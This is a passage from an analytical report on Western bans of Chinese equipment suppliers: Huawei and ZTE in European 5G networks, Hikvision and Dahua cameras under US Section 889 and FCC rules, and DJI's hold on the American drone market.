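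Germany chose a slower and narrower approach. In July 2024 the interior ministry agreed with the three main operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026, and replace the two firms' critical management software in the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. The base stations can stay. Strand Consult estimates that Huawei equipment runs 5G at about 58% of German mobile sites, compared with 59% in its late 2022 count.

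Across the EU, Strand Consult counts about 100 mobile networks with 5G. At the start of 2026, some 60 used only Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung for their radio equipment, and it expects another ten to do so by the time new EU rules take effect. In the remaining 30 or so, Chinese suppliers provide between 35% and 100% of the radio equipment, although the operators have already moved the 5G core to other suppliers. The same operator can appear on both sides of the division, depending on the country. These are Strand Consult's figures for the parts of two groups' radio networks that come from high-risk suppliers:

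| Country | Deutsche Telekom group | Vodafone brand |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 100% | 100% |
| Greece | 100% | 100% |
| Austria | 100% | |
| Hungary | | 100% |
| Romania | | 100% |
| Poland | 70% | |
| Spain | | 67% |
| Germany | 58% | 53% |
| Croatia | 50% | |

In another research note, Strand Consult put the Chinese firms' share of all installed radio equipment in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland at about 30% in early 2026. The consultancy wants these suppliers gone and presents the 30 networks as holdouts against a trend that most operators have accepted. A partial check from operators on the other side of the argument is GSMA Intelligence's study *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks*, which appeared in July 2026. It found that 71% of the operators surveyed, and 51% of the other respondents, had launched a network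 with equipment from a high-risk supplier in the past ten years. The survey counted any use at all, so it can't confirm Strand Consult's share estimates, but it is consistent with the Chinese firms remaining common and unevenly spread.

The EU toolbox had no penalties, so it worked where a government chose to legislate or an operator expected legislation. It could not force Germany, Italy and Spain to act as Sweden did. Strand Consult says those three countries hold more than 55% of the equipment still to be replaced.

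### Turning the toolbox into law

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act to end this unevenness. According to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), officials considered making the toolbox compulsory for 5G but chose a broader framework that could apply to any critical sector. The framework covers 18 sectors, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

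The procedure begins when the Commission or at least three member states ask for an EU-wide risk assessment of a supply chain, which identifies the key assets, the threats to them and their weak points. As first drafted, the law would also have let the Commission designate a foreign country as a source of cybersecurity risk, and suppliers with ties to that country could then count as high-risk. Once the EU publishes a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), an account of the draft in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique.

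Press reports and GSMA Intelligence have often described the deadline as three years from the law taking effect. Under the text, the three years begin when the list is published, which could be later. DLA Piper's guide *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) gives the same reading. Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028 and the removal to finish around 2031. On that timetable, an operator that still uses Huawei equipment today would have had eleven years since the toolbox to plan its removal.

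Members of the European Parliament have pressed for a shorter deadline, while member states asked for a more flexible one that could depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported the states' request, citing a proposal seen by Reuters. Operators oppose the plan more broadly, and their executives did so publicly in September 2026, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). The industry association Connect Europe wants governments to consider reimbursing the costs, as the American programme does.

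According to Politico, the member states dropped the power to designate countries in late November 2026 because they feared economic retaliation from China. Under the revised plan described in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), regulators could still order the removal of dangerous equipment but would judge companies one at a time. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The Chinese chamber welcomed the change.

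Losing country designations may not matter much for telephone networks, because only two Chinese firms, Huawei and ZTE, sell base stations in Europe on any scale, and a list of companies can include both. Country designations would matter more in markets with dozens of Chinese makers, where a buyer can switch from a listed brand to an unlisted one. The length of the deadline matters more to the operators, and the governments and Parliament still have to agree on it.

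### What removal would cost in Europe

Three cost estimates, each from an interested party, have shaped the European debate. The Commission, which wants the law, estimated in its impact assessment that mobile operators would spend €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, about €10–13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, put the cost at €30–40 billion. Seven operator groups paid for that study: Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone. The highest estimate, from the study KPMG prepared with the Chinese chamber, is that telecoms operators and related businesses would lose about €57 billion from 2026 to 2030, out of €367–370 billion for the whole EU economy.

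Huang (2026) pointed out in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* that much of the gap between the first two estimates comes from their scope. The Commission counted only mobile networks, while GSMA Intelligence also counted fixed broadband and transport links. GSMA Intelligence's figure for mobile networks alone is €16–22 billion, about 1.6 times the Commission's rather than three times.

| Estimate | Interest of the source | What it measures | Amount |
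|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Proposed the law | Mobile operators' costs over three years | €10–13 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Paid by seven operator groups | Replacing equipment in mobile networks | €16–22 billion |
| The same | The same | Fixed networks | About €5 billion |
| The same | The same | Transport networks | €9–12 billion |
| KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce | Represents Chinese companies | Losses to operators and related businesses over five years | About €57 billion |

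The remaining difference depends partly on whose estimate one trusts. GSMA Intelligence asked the seven groups, which serve nearly half of the EU's mobile connections, to estimate their own replacement costs, and then applied the average cost per connection to other operators. For the upper figure, it assumed that every other EU operator was as exposed as the seven. Its own data suggest that the others use high-risk suppliers less often, so the upper figure is probably too high. For the lower figure, it counted only operators with some sign of Chinese equipment in their mobile networks. The groups also had an obvious reason to estimate high. The Commission did not use operators' data. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the European Parliament's research service found the Commission's impact assessment made a strong case for reform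 but left several analytical gaps.

Operators would have paid some of this cost anyway, because network equipment wears out and goes out of date. An operator that replaces a Huawei base station a year early has brought that spending forward by a year. Suppose radio equipment lasts eight years and an operator's stock is evenly spread in age. The operator would then replace three-eighths of its stock in three years even without a ban. If GSMA Intelligence's midpoint for mobile networks, €19 billion, were the full price of replacing everything, about €7 billion of it would be ordinary renewal and €12 billion would be extra cost. The €12 billion falls within the Commission's range, but the eight-year lifespan is an assumption, and the extra cost would be higher if operators had only recently installed their 5G equipment. Giving operators more notice reduces the extra cost.

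Strand Consult makes the same argument with German figures. It estimates a cost of €50,000 for each of about 46,000 sites and gives a total of €2.5 billion (the multiplication gives €2.3 billion), or around €29 per resident, which it treats as modest. But it puts Deutsche Telekom's share at €1.1 billion and the company's spending on radio equipment in Germany at about €300 million a year. The work would therefore use up more than three and a half years of the company's usual budget, which is a heavy burden under a three-year deadline but a fairly light one over a decade.

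GSMA Intelligence also expects equipment prices to rise once fewer suppliers compete, by 24% in mobile networks, 19% in fixed networks and 10% in transport. That would add about €8.5 billion to the nearly €42 billion of spending planned for 2027 to 2030. Its method comes from merger control, where regulators estimate how much a firm could raise prices after buying a competitor. The method assumes that the remaining suppliers do not expand and no new ones enter. Strand Consult replies that prices generally fell over the past two decades even as the number of large suppliers shrank from more than twenty to a handful, and that Europe makes up only about 12% of world demand for radio equipment, too little to set the world price.

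Neither side has settled the point. Prices fell while Huawei was one of the competing suppliers, and a ban would remove it. The American programme showed that replacement equipment can run short even when the buyers are small rural carriers, and a European removal would place far larger orders with the same few makers.

### Huawei's share of the world market

Removal from some countries has hardly reduced Huawei's worldwide market share. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, adds up suppliers' revenue from broadband access, transport, mobile core, radio access and carrier routing equipment. Huawei's share of that revenue worldwide was a little under 30% in 2018, before most of the restrictions, about 29% in 2021 and around 30% in each of the following three years. In radio access equipment alone, Huawei had nearly a third of worldwide revenue in 2023, ahead of Ericsson, according to the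 research firm Omdia.

China explains much of Huawei's 29% share of worldwide telecoms equipment revenue in 2021. Dell'Oro put its share outside China at about 18%, just behind Ericsson and Nokia at about 20% each. If China made up 30% of the world market that year, Huawei would have needed about 55% of Chinese sales to reach 29% worldwide, and more than half its network revenue would have come from China. These figures predate most British and European removals, so they are weak evidence of how Huawei has done abroad since.

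Even a complete and fully obeyed European ban would take only 3.6 percentage points of the world market from Huawei and ZTE together, if their share of new European radio sales matches their 30% share of installed equipment and Europe is 12% of world demand (12% × 30%). The American programme is even smaller. Its whole budget, which covers labour and disposal as well as equipment, equals about 5% of one year's worldwide telecoms equipment sales of roughly $100 billion, and is spread over several years.

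Operators in much of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America remain free to buy from Huawei, and many do. Huawei's steepest loss abroad since 2019 was in smartphones, and American export controls on chips and software caused it, not government orders to remove equipment from telephone networks.

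## Did banning Hikvision and Dahua remove their cameras?

Section 889 bound only a small part of the buyers of surveillance cameras. A government can order every large phone company to change suppliers, but cameras go to schools, shops, warehouses and homes, usually through a distributor and a local installer. Hikvision's and Dahua's American business still shrank, though Hikvision's sales started to fall before the ban took effect. Federal agencies now find very few cameras that carry either name. But a big American distributor still listed thousands of the two companies' products at the end of 2025, and some buyers who avoided the names got the same hardware under another brand.

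### Falling sales before the deadline

Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018, a year before Part A took effect. Hikvision's managers told analysts that their American business had shrunk in 2018 because of "non-market factors", which IPVM took to mean the ban (*Hikvision Admits USA Sales Falling*). IPVM reported in *US Government Ban of Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei Takes Effect Now* (2019) that Hikvision later dated the start of the decline to the second half of 2018. No agency or contractor had to do anything differently yet, so customers must have been reacting to news of the ban.

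Hikvision did not say how much business it had lost. IPVM estimated that the United States provided about 5% of Hikvision's worldwide revenue of more than $7 billion, or at least $350 million a year. It expected sales to fall mainly in large projects and in cameras that Hikvision made for other brands, because those customers worried more about federal law and cybersecurity. It thought small businesses would keep buying. Some of them were getting a discount, since ADI, the largest American distributor of security equipment, held five "flash sales" of Hikvision products in the first three months of 2019.

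Part B and the grant rule followed in August 2020, and Hikvision reported that year that American sales were still falling. In November 2023, a year after the FCC stopped approving new models, IPVM's *Hikvision Overview* again described falling US revenue and weaker camera sales at ADI. Neither report gives the size of the decline, so they can't show which rule reduced sales the most.

Purchases by schools and local governments are easier to follow. Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios (2022), in *Banned in D.C.*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, searched state and local purchasing records for the names of the five Section 889 companies. They found 1,681 public bodies that had bought covered equipment, more than half of them school districts:

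| Year | Purchases | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 510 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 788 | 7.0 |
| 2017 | 956 | 13.5 |
| 2018 | 1,139 | 8.7 |
| 2019 | 1,029 | 5.0 |
| 2020 | 626 | 6.0 |
| 2021 | 632 | 2.2 |

The number of purchases fell by 45% between 2018 and 2021, although Section 889 applied to these buyers only when they spent federal grants. The table covers phones, radios and network equipment as well as cameras, and one Michigan university accounts for $15.1 million of the total because it bought a Huawei mobile network. Schools also closed for much of 2020, which may have delayed orders. Because the researchers searched for company names, a school that switched to Hikvision cameras sold under another brand would appear to have stopped buying Hikvision cameras.

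Local buyers had a financial reason to keep buying Hikvision. A basic Hikvision dome camera sold for about $90, while similar models from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean firms cost more than twice as much. By October 2022 only five states had restricted such purchases on security grounds. Two of them, Texas and Georgia, restricted only who could sell the cameras, so a Texas agency that could not buy from Hikvision could legally buy the same camera from a local dealer, as most public bodies already did.

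These purchases were small compared with the private market. Without the Michigan network, they average about $4.3 million a year for all five companies, a little over 1% of Hikvision's American revenue alone. Even if the database missed nine purchases in ten, the figure would be about 12%. Bloomberg's *Banned Chinese Security Cameras Are Almost Impossible to Remove* (2019) cites a projection by the Freedonia Group, a market research firm, that government purchases of cameras from all makers would reach $705 million in 2021. But judging by the records, little of this money seems to have bought equipment sold under the Hikvision or Dahua name.

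### One factory, many brands

In relabelling, Dahua builds a camera and loads its firmware, the built-in software that runs it, and another company orders the same model with its own logo, model number and menu colours. The hardware and firmware stay essentially the same, according to IPVM's *SIA Plays Dumb On OEMs And Hikua Ban*. The second company sells the camera to a distributor, which supplies a reseller, which may offer it on GSA Advantage, the federal government's online store. The reseller certifies that the product complies with Section 889, usually relying on what the brand owner has told it, and the agency accepts the certificate. The buyer sees a familiar name on the box and has no easy way to learn who made the camera.

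The Intercept (2021) and IPVM traced several devices along this chain. In September 2020 the Army bought an Amcrest-branded video recorder to store footage of fish at a site near Walla Walla, Washington. IPVM identified it as a Dahua model by its identical ventilation panels, matching rear sockets and nearly identical software. The Army replied that neither Amcrest nor the reseller was on the list of prohibited companies. Amcrest said it designs its products in Houston and uses contract manufacturers, but confirmed that the products do not comply with Section 889. The reseller said it had not known the recorder's origin.

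The Air Force bought cameras from Lorex, a brand that Dahua had owned outright since 2018. Section 889 covers subsidiaries whether or not it names them, so checking who owned Lorex would have been enough to rule it out. The Intercept found similar purchases by the Navy, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Drug Enforcement Administration bought nine Lorex hard drives through the GSA, according to Fox Business' *U.S. government purchased Chinese technology despite ban*. Most of these orders were small, and the 2021 investigation did not estimate how much relabelled equipment the government had bought in total.

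Relabelled cameras pose the same spying risk as the originals because they keep the same firmware, including its flaws. In May 2020, products sold by Dahua and 22 resellers turned out to contain built-in passwords that could give an outsider full access to cloud-connected equipment. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against ADI's parent company, Resideo, gives this as one of several examples. It also alleges that ADI sold relabelled Dahua cameras under its own Capture brand in 2021 and 2022, after both parts of Section 889 were in force.

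Prosecutors say some relabelling was fraud. They charged Tamer Zakhary, the head of the New Jersey company Packetalk, with lying to police forces and other public bodies about where its cameras came from. 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras* reports that those customers bought at least $35 million of equipment from Packetalk, more than $15 million of it with federal money. Not all of the equipment was Dahua's, but $35 million from one supplier in one state is close to the $45 million that Corrigan and colleagues counted nationwide for all five companies over seven years. Searches by brand name may therefore miss a great deal of spending.

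In emails quoted in the charges, Zakhary asked Dahua for a better price because its competitors were not on a government blacklist. He told the FBI that he considered the cameras compliant because they ran Packetalk's software.

### The chip under the label

Section 889 also covers cameras built around HiSilicon processors, so it can apply to cameras that have no connection to Hikvision or Dahua. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that chips from Huawei, HiSilicon's parent, powered about 60% of surveillance cameras.

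The rule therefore affected manufacturers that had no dispute with the US government. Hanwha Techwin, a South Korean competitor that stood to gain from the ban, was still phasing HiSilicon chips out of some of its own models when Part A took effect. Installers who had switched from Hikvision to Uniview or TVT, two Chinese makers that Section 889 does not name, had often bought cameras with the same processors. Almost no manufacturers published which chips they used, and one brand might use different chips in different models, so IPVM bought cameras and took them apart. It found a HiSilicon processor in a Honeywell camera that also matched a Dahua model and came from a line that had been available on GSA Advantage.

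Few agencies could check their cameras by opening them. A buyer with 500 cameras of 40 models would have to open one of each model to identify its processor, and do so again whenever a manufacturer changed a model's parts without changing its name. The alternative was to trust the manufacturer to disclose which chips it used. Pelco, an American brand, published a list that marked its models with Huawei chips as banned for government use, but in 2019 IPVM found few other companies that did the same.

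### Counting cameras in federal buildings

In July 2019, a month before Part A of Section 889 took effect, the security company Forescout could see at least 1,700 Hikvision and Dahua cameras still running in places covered by the ban. It thought the real number was much higher, because most agencies had no complete record of the devices on their networks. The Department of Homeland Security had told agencies years earlier to track every connected device, but only 35% had fully complied by December 2018. Section 889 stopped agencies from buying more of the cameras but let them keep the ones they had, although Bloomberg described the deadline as one for removing them.

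The best evidence of what happened next comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Telecommunications* (2026), GAO examined six departments with intelligence functions. Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury told GAO that they had found no covered equipment on their computer networks since 2019. The Energy Department found one possible device in December 2025 and was checking whether the scan had misidentified it. The Defense Department found three and had cut them off from outside access while it arranged to remove them.

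In 2019 the Defense Department found more than 300 networked cameras and recorders made by the companies that Section 889 names, over 40% of them in secure spaces. It also found more than 1,000 that were not connected to its main network. Officials discussed what to do in 2021 but could not agree, and took no action at the time. One official told GAO that most of the unconnected devices were probably gone anyway, because the department usually replaces such equipment when its warranty expires and outdoor cameras last about five years. If so, the purchasing ban worked mainly by preventing new orders while the old cameras wore out.

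The small numbers from 2025 may be too low because the auditors asked departments to search only for the five companies themselves, not for their subsidiaries or affiliates, of which no authoritative public list exists. The department's 2019 count of networked devices rose from just over 300 to about 1,500 when it also included subsidiaries, affiliates and several brands that had admitted selling covered products. Some of the added devices may have been legal models from those brands, so the true figure lay somewhere in between. Network scans also miss classified systems and cameras that are not connected.

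Treasury learned that its buildings contained relabelled cameras only because investigators were pursuing Aventura Technologies, a New York company that sold Chinese equipment as American-made. Aventura pleaded guilty in March 2024, according to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024). GAO audited equipment in use and did not measure how many purchases had broken the law since 2019. Corrigan and colleagues noted in 2022 that journalists and industry researchers, not government disclosures, had revealed the known violations.

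Vicky Hartzler promised to keep a Chinese surveillance network out of federal agencies. By that test, the narrowest one, Section 889 seems to have largely succeeded for equipment sold under its makers' own names. There is too little evidence to say whether it succeeded for relabelled equipment.

### The 2022 order and Dahua's exit

The FCC's November 2022 order was the first US measure that could stop a shop or household from buying a new Hikvision or Dahua model. But already authorized models stayed on sale, and the two companies could seek approval for new ones if they showed that they would keep the cameras from reaching prohibited customers such as government agencies and critical infrastructure, according to ABI Research's *U.S. Video Surveillance Market Takes Another Hit from Trade Wars* (2025). In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld most of the order but told the FCC to justify its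 broad definition of critical infrastructure.

Three years after the order, the Nebraska Attorney General found thousands of Hikvision and Dahua products on ADI's website. The lawsuit also counted how many of ADI's products carried a label of compliance with Section 889:

| Product | Number listed | Labelled compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet cameras | 804 | 25% |
| Dome cameras | 1,011 | 31% |
| Network video recorders | 2,152 | 9% |

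The catalogue is hard to reconcile with ABI Research's view that the FCC had effectively stopped the two companies' sales. However, a missing label does not prove that a product breaks the rule, and a listing does not prove that the product was sold. The FCC prohibited older models in June 2026, but for these two makers the prohibition covers only security uses.

Dahua first sold Lorex, its consumer brand, to Skywatch for $72 million, as sen.news reported. In January 2024 it sold Dahua Technology USA, its last American subsidiary, for $15 million. The buyer was a unit of a Taiwanese film company, according to Lee (2024), in *In the News*, and the business became part of Luminys Systems, which belongs to the Taiwanese electronics group Foxlink. In a letter to dealers obtained by SecurityInfoWatch (*Dahua Technology selling off North American business*), Dahua described a complete change of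 ownership meant to secure long-term growth in North America.

The sale of Dahua's American business may have changed little except who sold the cameras. In November 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) asked the FCC to investigate whether the deal was a way around the rules. They cited analysts who thought that Foxlink could not write replacement firmware in the near future, so Dahua's engineers in China would continue to control the software. Luminys, the new owner, said in *Transparency and Transition* that its first priority was to serve existing customers. A transaction like this reduces Dahua's reported American sales to zero, even if the same factory continues to supply the same dealers.

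Some competitors gained from the bans. Vivotek, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made 55% of its sales in the United States in 2024. Motorola opened a plant in Texas in 2021 to make compliant cameras, though it probably still depends on imported components. ABI Research thinks Axis of Sweden and Hanwha also benefited, but it gives no figures for their American market shares.

### What the American losses cost the two firms

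Hikvision's worldwide revenue rose from more than $7 billion in 2018 to $12.95 billion in 2025, according to Hikvision (2026). Losing all of the roughly $350 million it earned in the United States in 2018 would equal less than 3% of its 2025 revenue. IPVM thought the American market might have been worth $1 billion a year to the company in better political conditions, which is nearly 8% of its 2025 revenue.

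Hikvision's business depends mostly on China. In 2019, when its American sales were already falling, IPVM judged that a slowdown in Chinese government spending was the bigger problem. Growth has since stalled, with revenue almost unchanged in 2025, although sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 12% higher than a year before. Emerging markets helped raise overseas sales to RMB 27.2 billion ($3.8 billion) in 2025, 29% of the total. These totals make the camera business look somewhat stronger than it is, because more than a quarter of revenue now comes from newer lines that Hikvision calls its innovative business.

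Dahua's revenue fell only 0.1% in 2024, to RMB 32.2 billion (about $4.5 billion), even though it gave up its American subsidiary in January. Its two American businesses sold for a total of $87 million, about 2% of that revenue.

Other governments also restricted the cameras, but mainly in their own buildings. Rodney Bosch of the trade magazine SDM reported that Britain had told its departments to stop installing Hikvision and Dahua cameras and to consider removing those they had. Australia removed the companies' cameras from government facilities. These measures have the same narrow aim as Part A and don't restrict private customers.

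### Did the 2022 rule work where the 2019 ban failed?

The purchasing ban in Section 889 seems to have reduced sales before the FCC's product ban. Sales had been falling for four years when the FCC issued its order, and the largest customers reacted first, as one would expect from a rule that threatened contractors. The FCC order reached the private buyers whom Section 889 had left out, and Dahua sold its last American subsidiary fourteen months later.

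A simple comparison of sales before and after November 2022 would attribute some effects of other events to the FCC's rule. The Commerce Department put both companies on the Entity List in October 2019. Home Depot, Lowe's and Best Buy stopped selling Dahua cameras in 2021 after reports of the company's part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, though no purchasing rule required them to. The FCC had proposed its rule in June 2021, which gave distributors more than a year to look for other suppliers. Tariffs raised the price of Chinese cameras in 2025, and ABI Research expects the tariffs to delay any recovery.

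The two rules should affect sales differently. Section 889 should cut sales to agencies, contractors and the large installers who serve them, either soon after August 2018 or in the months around each deadline, while small shops and homeowners keep buying. The FCC order should reduce sales to all buyers gradually, because it blocks new models. Suppose a manufacturer normally replaces a quarter of its range every year. After three years without new approvals, three-quarters of the models it sells in America would already have been replaced elsewhere. Buyers would gradually switch to competitors as their cameras improved, and the remaining sales would increasingly be of old models.

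Separating these effects would require monthly sales data from a distributor such as ADI, broken down by customer type and model age. Customs records of camera imports from each factory, regardless of brand, would show whether Dahua's shipments fell after it sold its subsidiary. Comparing the US with countries that did not restrict private buyers would help account for worldwide trends. In accounts from 2018 and 2019, large installers and project customers left first and small businesses stayed, as expected from Section 889. The continued decline in 2023 is consistent with either rule.

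## Why did DJI keep most of the American drone market?

Until 22 December 2025, no federal rule stopped an American farmer, estate agent or hobbyist from buying a newly released DJI drone. Earlier restrictions applied to soldiers, then to other federal employees, then to the police and fire departments of particular states. These customers buy only a small share of the drones sold in the United States. DJI made almost all the drones that researchers detected flying in the United States in 2025. The FCC's Covered List entry that December was the first measure to affect every buyer, and retailers were still selling older DJI models a year later.

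### From the Army to the states

The Army acted first, ordering its units in August 2017 to stop using DJI drones because of cybersecurity weaknesses. Two years later, Congress barred the whole Defense Department from buying or flying Chinese-made drones. In late 2019, the Interior Department, which uses drones to survey land and monitor wildfires, grounded its fleet of about 800 except for emergencies. Nearly all of the drones came from China or contained Chinese parts. By October 2020, the department was letting drones fly again under certain conditions, according to Crowell's *Concerns Over Chinese Made Drones Continue* (2020), while the Justice Department was limiting the use of its own funds for Chinese-made aircraft.

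In December 2020 the Commerce Department put DJI on the Entity List, accusing it of enabling human rights abuses in China through high-tech surveillance. Americans could still buy DJI's drones after the listing. In October 2022 the Pentagon added DJI to its list of Chinese military companies, a designation that then carried no immediate penalty.

Some states went further than Washington, with bans that can also cover purchases made with local taxes. Florida's rule of April 2023 required state and local agencies, including police and fire departments, to stop flying DJI drones and choose from approved manufacturers. ABC News reported in December 2024 that Tennessee had stopped its public agencies from buying DJI products.

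The American Security Drone Act, which Congress passed in December 2023, stopped nearly all federal agencies from buying drones made by Chinese companies. Its ban on using federal grants and contracts to buy or operate these drones took effect on 22 December 2025, the same day the FCC added foreign-made drones to its Covered List. If police forces bought fewer DJI drones in 2026, it will be hard to tell which rule was responsible.

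### What the market figures count

Drone Industry Insights, a German research firm, analysed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) drone register up to mid-2020 and found that DJI had made about three-quarters of the aircraft, while no rival had made as much as 5%. A registration lasts three years, so a drone bought in 2018 counted as much as one bought in 2020. Hobbyists don't have to register drones lighter than 250 grams, such as DJI's popular Mini series. The analysis also came too early to show any effect of the Entity List or the state bans.

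The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2024), an advocacy group critical of DJI, reported that the company made more than half of all drones sold in the United States, nearly 80% of those sold to consumers, and 90% of those used by public safety agencies in 2020. By these figures, three years after the Army's order, police and fire departments relied on DJI at least as heavily as hobbyists did.

The largest recent count comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. Most drones in the United States now have to broadcast an identifying radio signal, called Remote ID. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes a project that began in November 2024 and combines these signals with registration and air traffic data. The project used 166 sensors at 64 locations, according to the trade site DroneXL. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*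 reports that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected, Skydio slightly more than 1%, and all other manufacturers together less than 2.4%. Five DJI models accounted for 54%.

| Date | Restriction or measurement | Buyers bound, or drones counted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army stops using DJI drones | Army units |
| Late 2019 | Interior grounds its fleet; Congress bars Chinese drones from the military | Two departments |
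| *Mid-2020* | *DJI has about three-quarters* | *Drones on the FAA register* |
| *2020* | *DJI has 90%* | *Drones used by public safety agencies* |
| December 2020 | Entity List | No buyers; American suppliers need licences |
| April 2023 | Florida's rule | State and local agencies in Florida |
| December 2023 | American Security Drone Act | Federal agencies; grant recipients from December 2025 |
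| *2025* | *DJI has more than 96%* | *Drones detected by Remote ID sensors* |
| December 2025 | Covered List | Every buyer, for new models |

The rise from about 75% to 96% doesn't prove that DJI's share grew, because the two studies counted different things. ASSURE's sensors recorded a drone only if somebody flew it nearby, and the project concentrated on urban areas. Farm drones are probably underrepresented, and homemade drones without Remote ID don't appear at all. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an earlier study in the same series, also found DJI dominant but noted two limitations, the short range of the signals and poor access to large airports.

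The count also can't show whether DJI's sales fell recently. Suppose Americans use 100 drones, 96 of them DJI's, and each lasts four years, so they normally buy 24 DJI drones and one other drone a year. Then a shortage cuts DJI's sales to 12 for a year. If the 12 customers who miss out keep flying their old drones, DJI still has 96 of the 100 in use, despite selling half as many. If they all buy another brand, DJI's share falls to 84%. The 96% figure is therefore good evidence that few owners had switched by late 2025, but weak evidence of how many drones DJI was selling.

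A fall in sales is plausible, because DJI had supply problems in the United States well before the FCC acted. In October 2024 the company said that American customs officials were holding up some of its shipments under a law against goods made with forced labour, and denied using such labour. In May 2025 it launched the Mavic 4 Pro, the top model in its consumer range, but did not officially sell it in America.

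DroneXL puts DJI's share of American sales at between 76% and 90%, a range too wide to show a modest decline. Axon, which sells systems for detecting unwanted drones, reported that DJI's share of its detections fell from 95% in 2024 to 83% in 2025. Axon announced the figures at a London arms fair, and they may include detections in other countries. Detections of homemade drones also more than quadrupled, so the drop does not necessarily mean that DJI lost customers to other manufacturers.

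### Who buys drones

Government agencies own too few drones for their choices to decide the market. Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* cites estimates that American public safety agencies use roughly 25,000 DJI drones. That is about 5.5% of the 453,635 drones registered with the FAA for commercial use in November 2025, so if all these agencies switched to another maker, DJI's share of the commercial fleet would fall by about five or six percentage points. The effect would be smaller if hobbyists' drones were counted. These figures count existing drones rather than annual purchases, and some registered drones no longer fly, but the estimate would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

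Most of the drones that ASSURE detected were small camera models, which people use to photograph houses, inspect roofs or film holidays. The owners generally had no federal contract to lose. Their footage was rarely secret, so they had little reason to pay more for a drone that protected it better.

Most Western makers of consumer drones had also given up before the bans could help them. The Californian firm 3D Robotics stopped making drones in 2016, and GoPro left the market in 2018. Skydio, another Californian company, challenged DJI in 2019 with a $999 drone that could follow a person and avoid trees by itself. In August 2023 it stopped selling to consumers to concentrate on businesses, the police and the military. Hobbyists who wanted to avoid DJI could still buy from Autel, which is also Chinese.

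Skydio's decision made commercial sense. By 2026 it had shipped 60,000 drones to more than 3,800 customers, or about 16 each, according to Robotics Press. The Army had ordered about 3,000 more for $52 million, and investors valued the company at $4.4 billion, double its 2023 valuation. The restrictions appear to have helped build up an American manufacturer for the armed forces, if that was their aim, but Skydio's success gave ordinary buyers no alternative to DJI.

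The 1% figure is also a poor measure of Skydio's share of its strongest market. The 60,000 drones Skydio has shipped equal about 13% of the FAA's commercial registrations, but not all of them are still flying in the United States, because some went to the armed forces or abroad and others have worn out. ASSURE's sensors mostly recorded small consumer models that Skydio no longer makes, so DJI's share of the police or inspection market could be well below 96%.

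### Price, performance and the approved list

The Army's order works out at about $17,000 per drone. DJI's Mini 4 Pro, the model that ASSURE detected most often, cost $759 when it went on sale in 2023. Part of the difference comes from the military drone's better sensors and secure radios, and the Army's price may also include support. Even so, the prices reflect very different markets, since an estate agent who wants pictures of a roof doesn't need a secure military radio.

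The Interior Department needed replacements for drones it already used. In an internal memo reported by the Financial Times, officials found that the government-approved models cost eight to fourteen times as much as the department's previous drones. They also estimated that relying on those models alone had reduced the department's sensor capabilities by 95%. American drones have improved since the memo was written several years ago, but these gaps in price and capability help explain why customers who were free to choose stayed with DJI.

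The approved models were those on the Pentagon's Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) list, which started in 2020 with five drones. The Pentagon intended the list for military units, so it checked the drones' security and their suitability for reconnaissance. Other public bodies then used the list to decide which drones they could safely buy. Florida at first approved only the five companies that made the original drones. A fire department that wanted a cheap thermal camera, or a transport department that wanted to survey a bridge, had to choose among drones designed for soldiers.

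The Pentagon has since added many more models to its approved list. But approval doesn't lower a drone's price, and the companies on the list made far fewer drones than DJI, so they had much less of the production experience that brings costs down.

Florida's agencies often had to replace working equipment before it wore out. The state later set aside $25 million to help them, and Skydio started a programme to replenish police fleets, according to *Compromised Air Space* in the trade magazine *Officer*. Money on that scale can change which drones sheriffs fly, but it doesn't affect what Florida's photographers and roofers buy.

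### Why the FCC's rule reaches further

A procurement ban depends on thousands of separate agencies obeying it, whereas the FCC's rule takes effect at the border and leaves customers no choice.

The December 2025 entry has two parts. The broader one covers all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, including motors, batteries and navigation systems. The other names DJI and Autel and is based on the fiscal 2025 defence act, which gave national security agencies one year to decide whether the two firms' equipment posed an unacceptable risk. The act required the FCC to list the equipment if no agency reached a decision. The FCC acted one day before the deadline.

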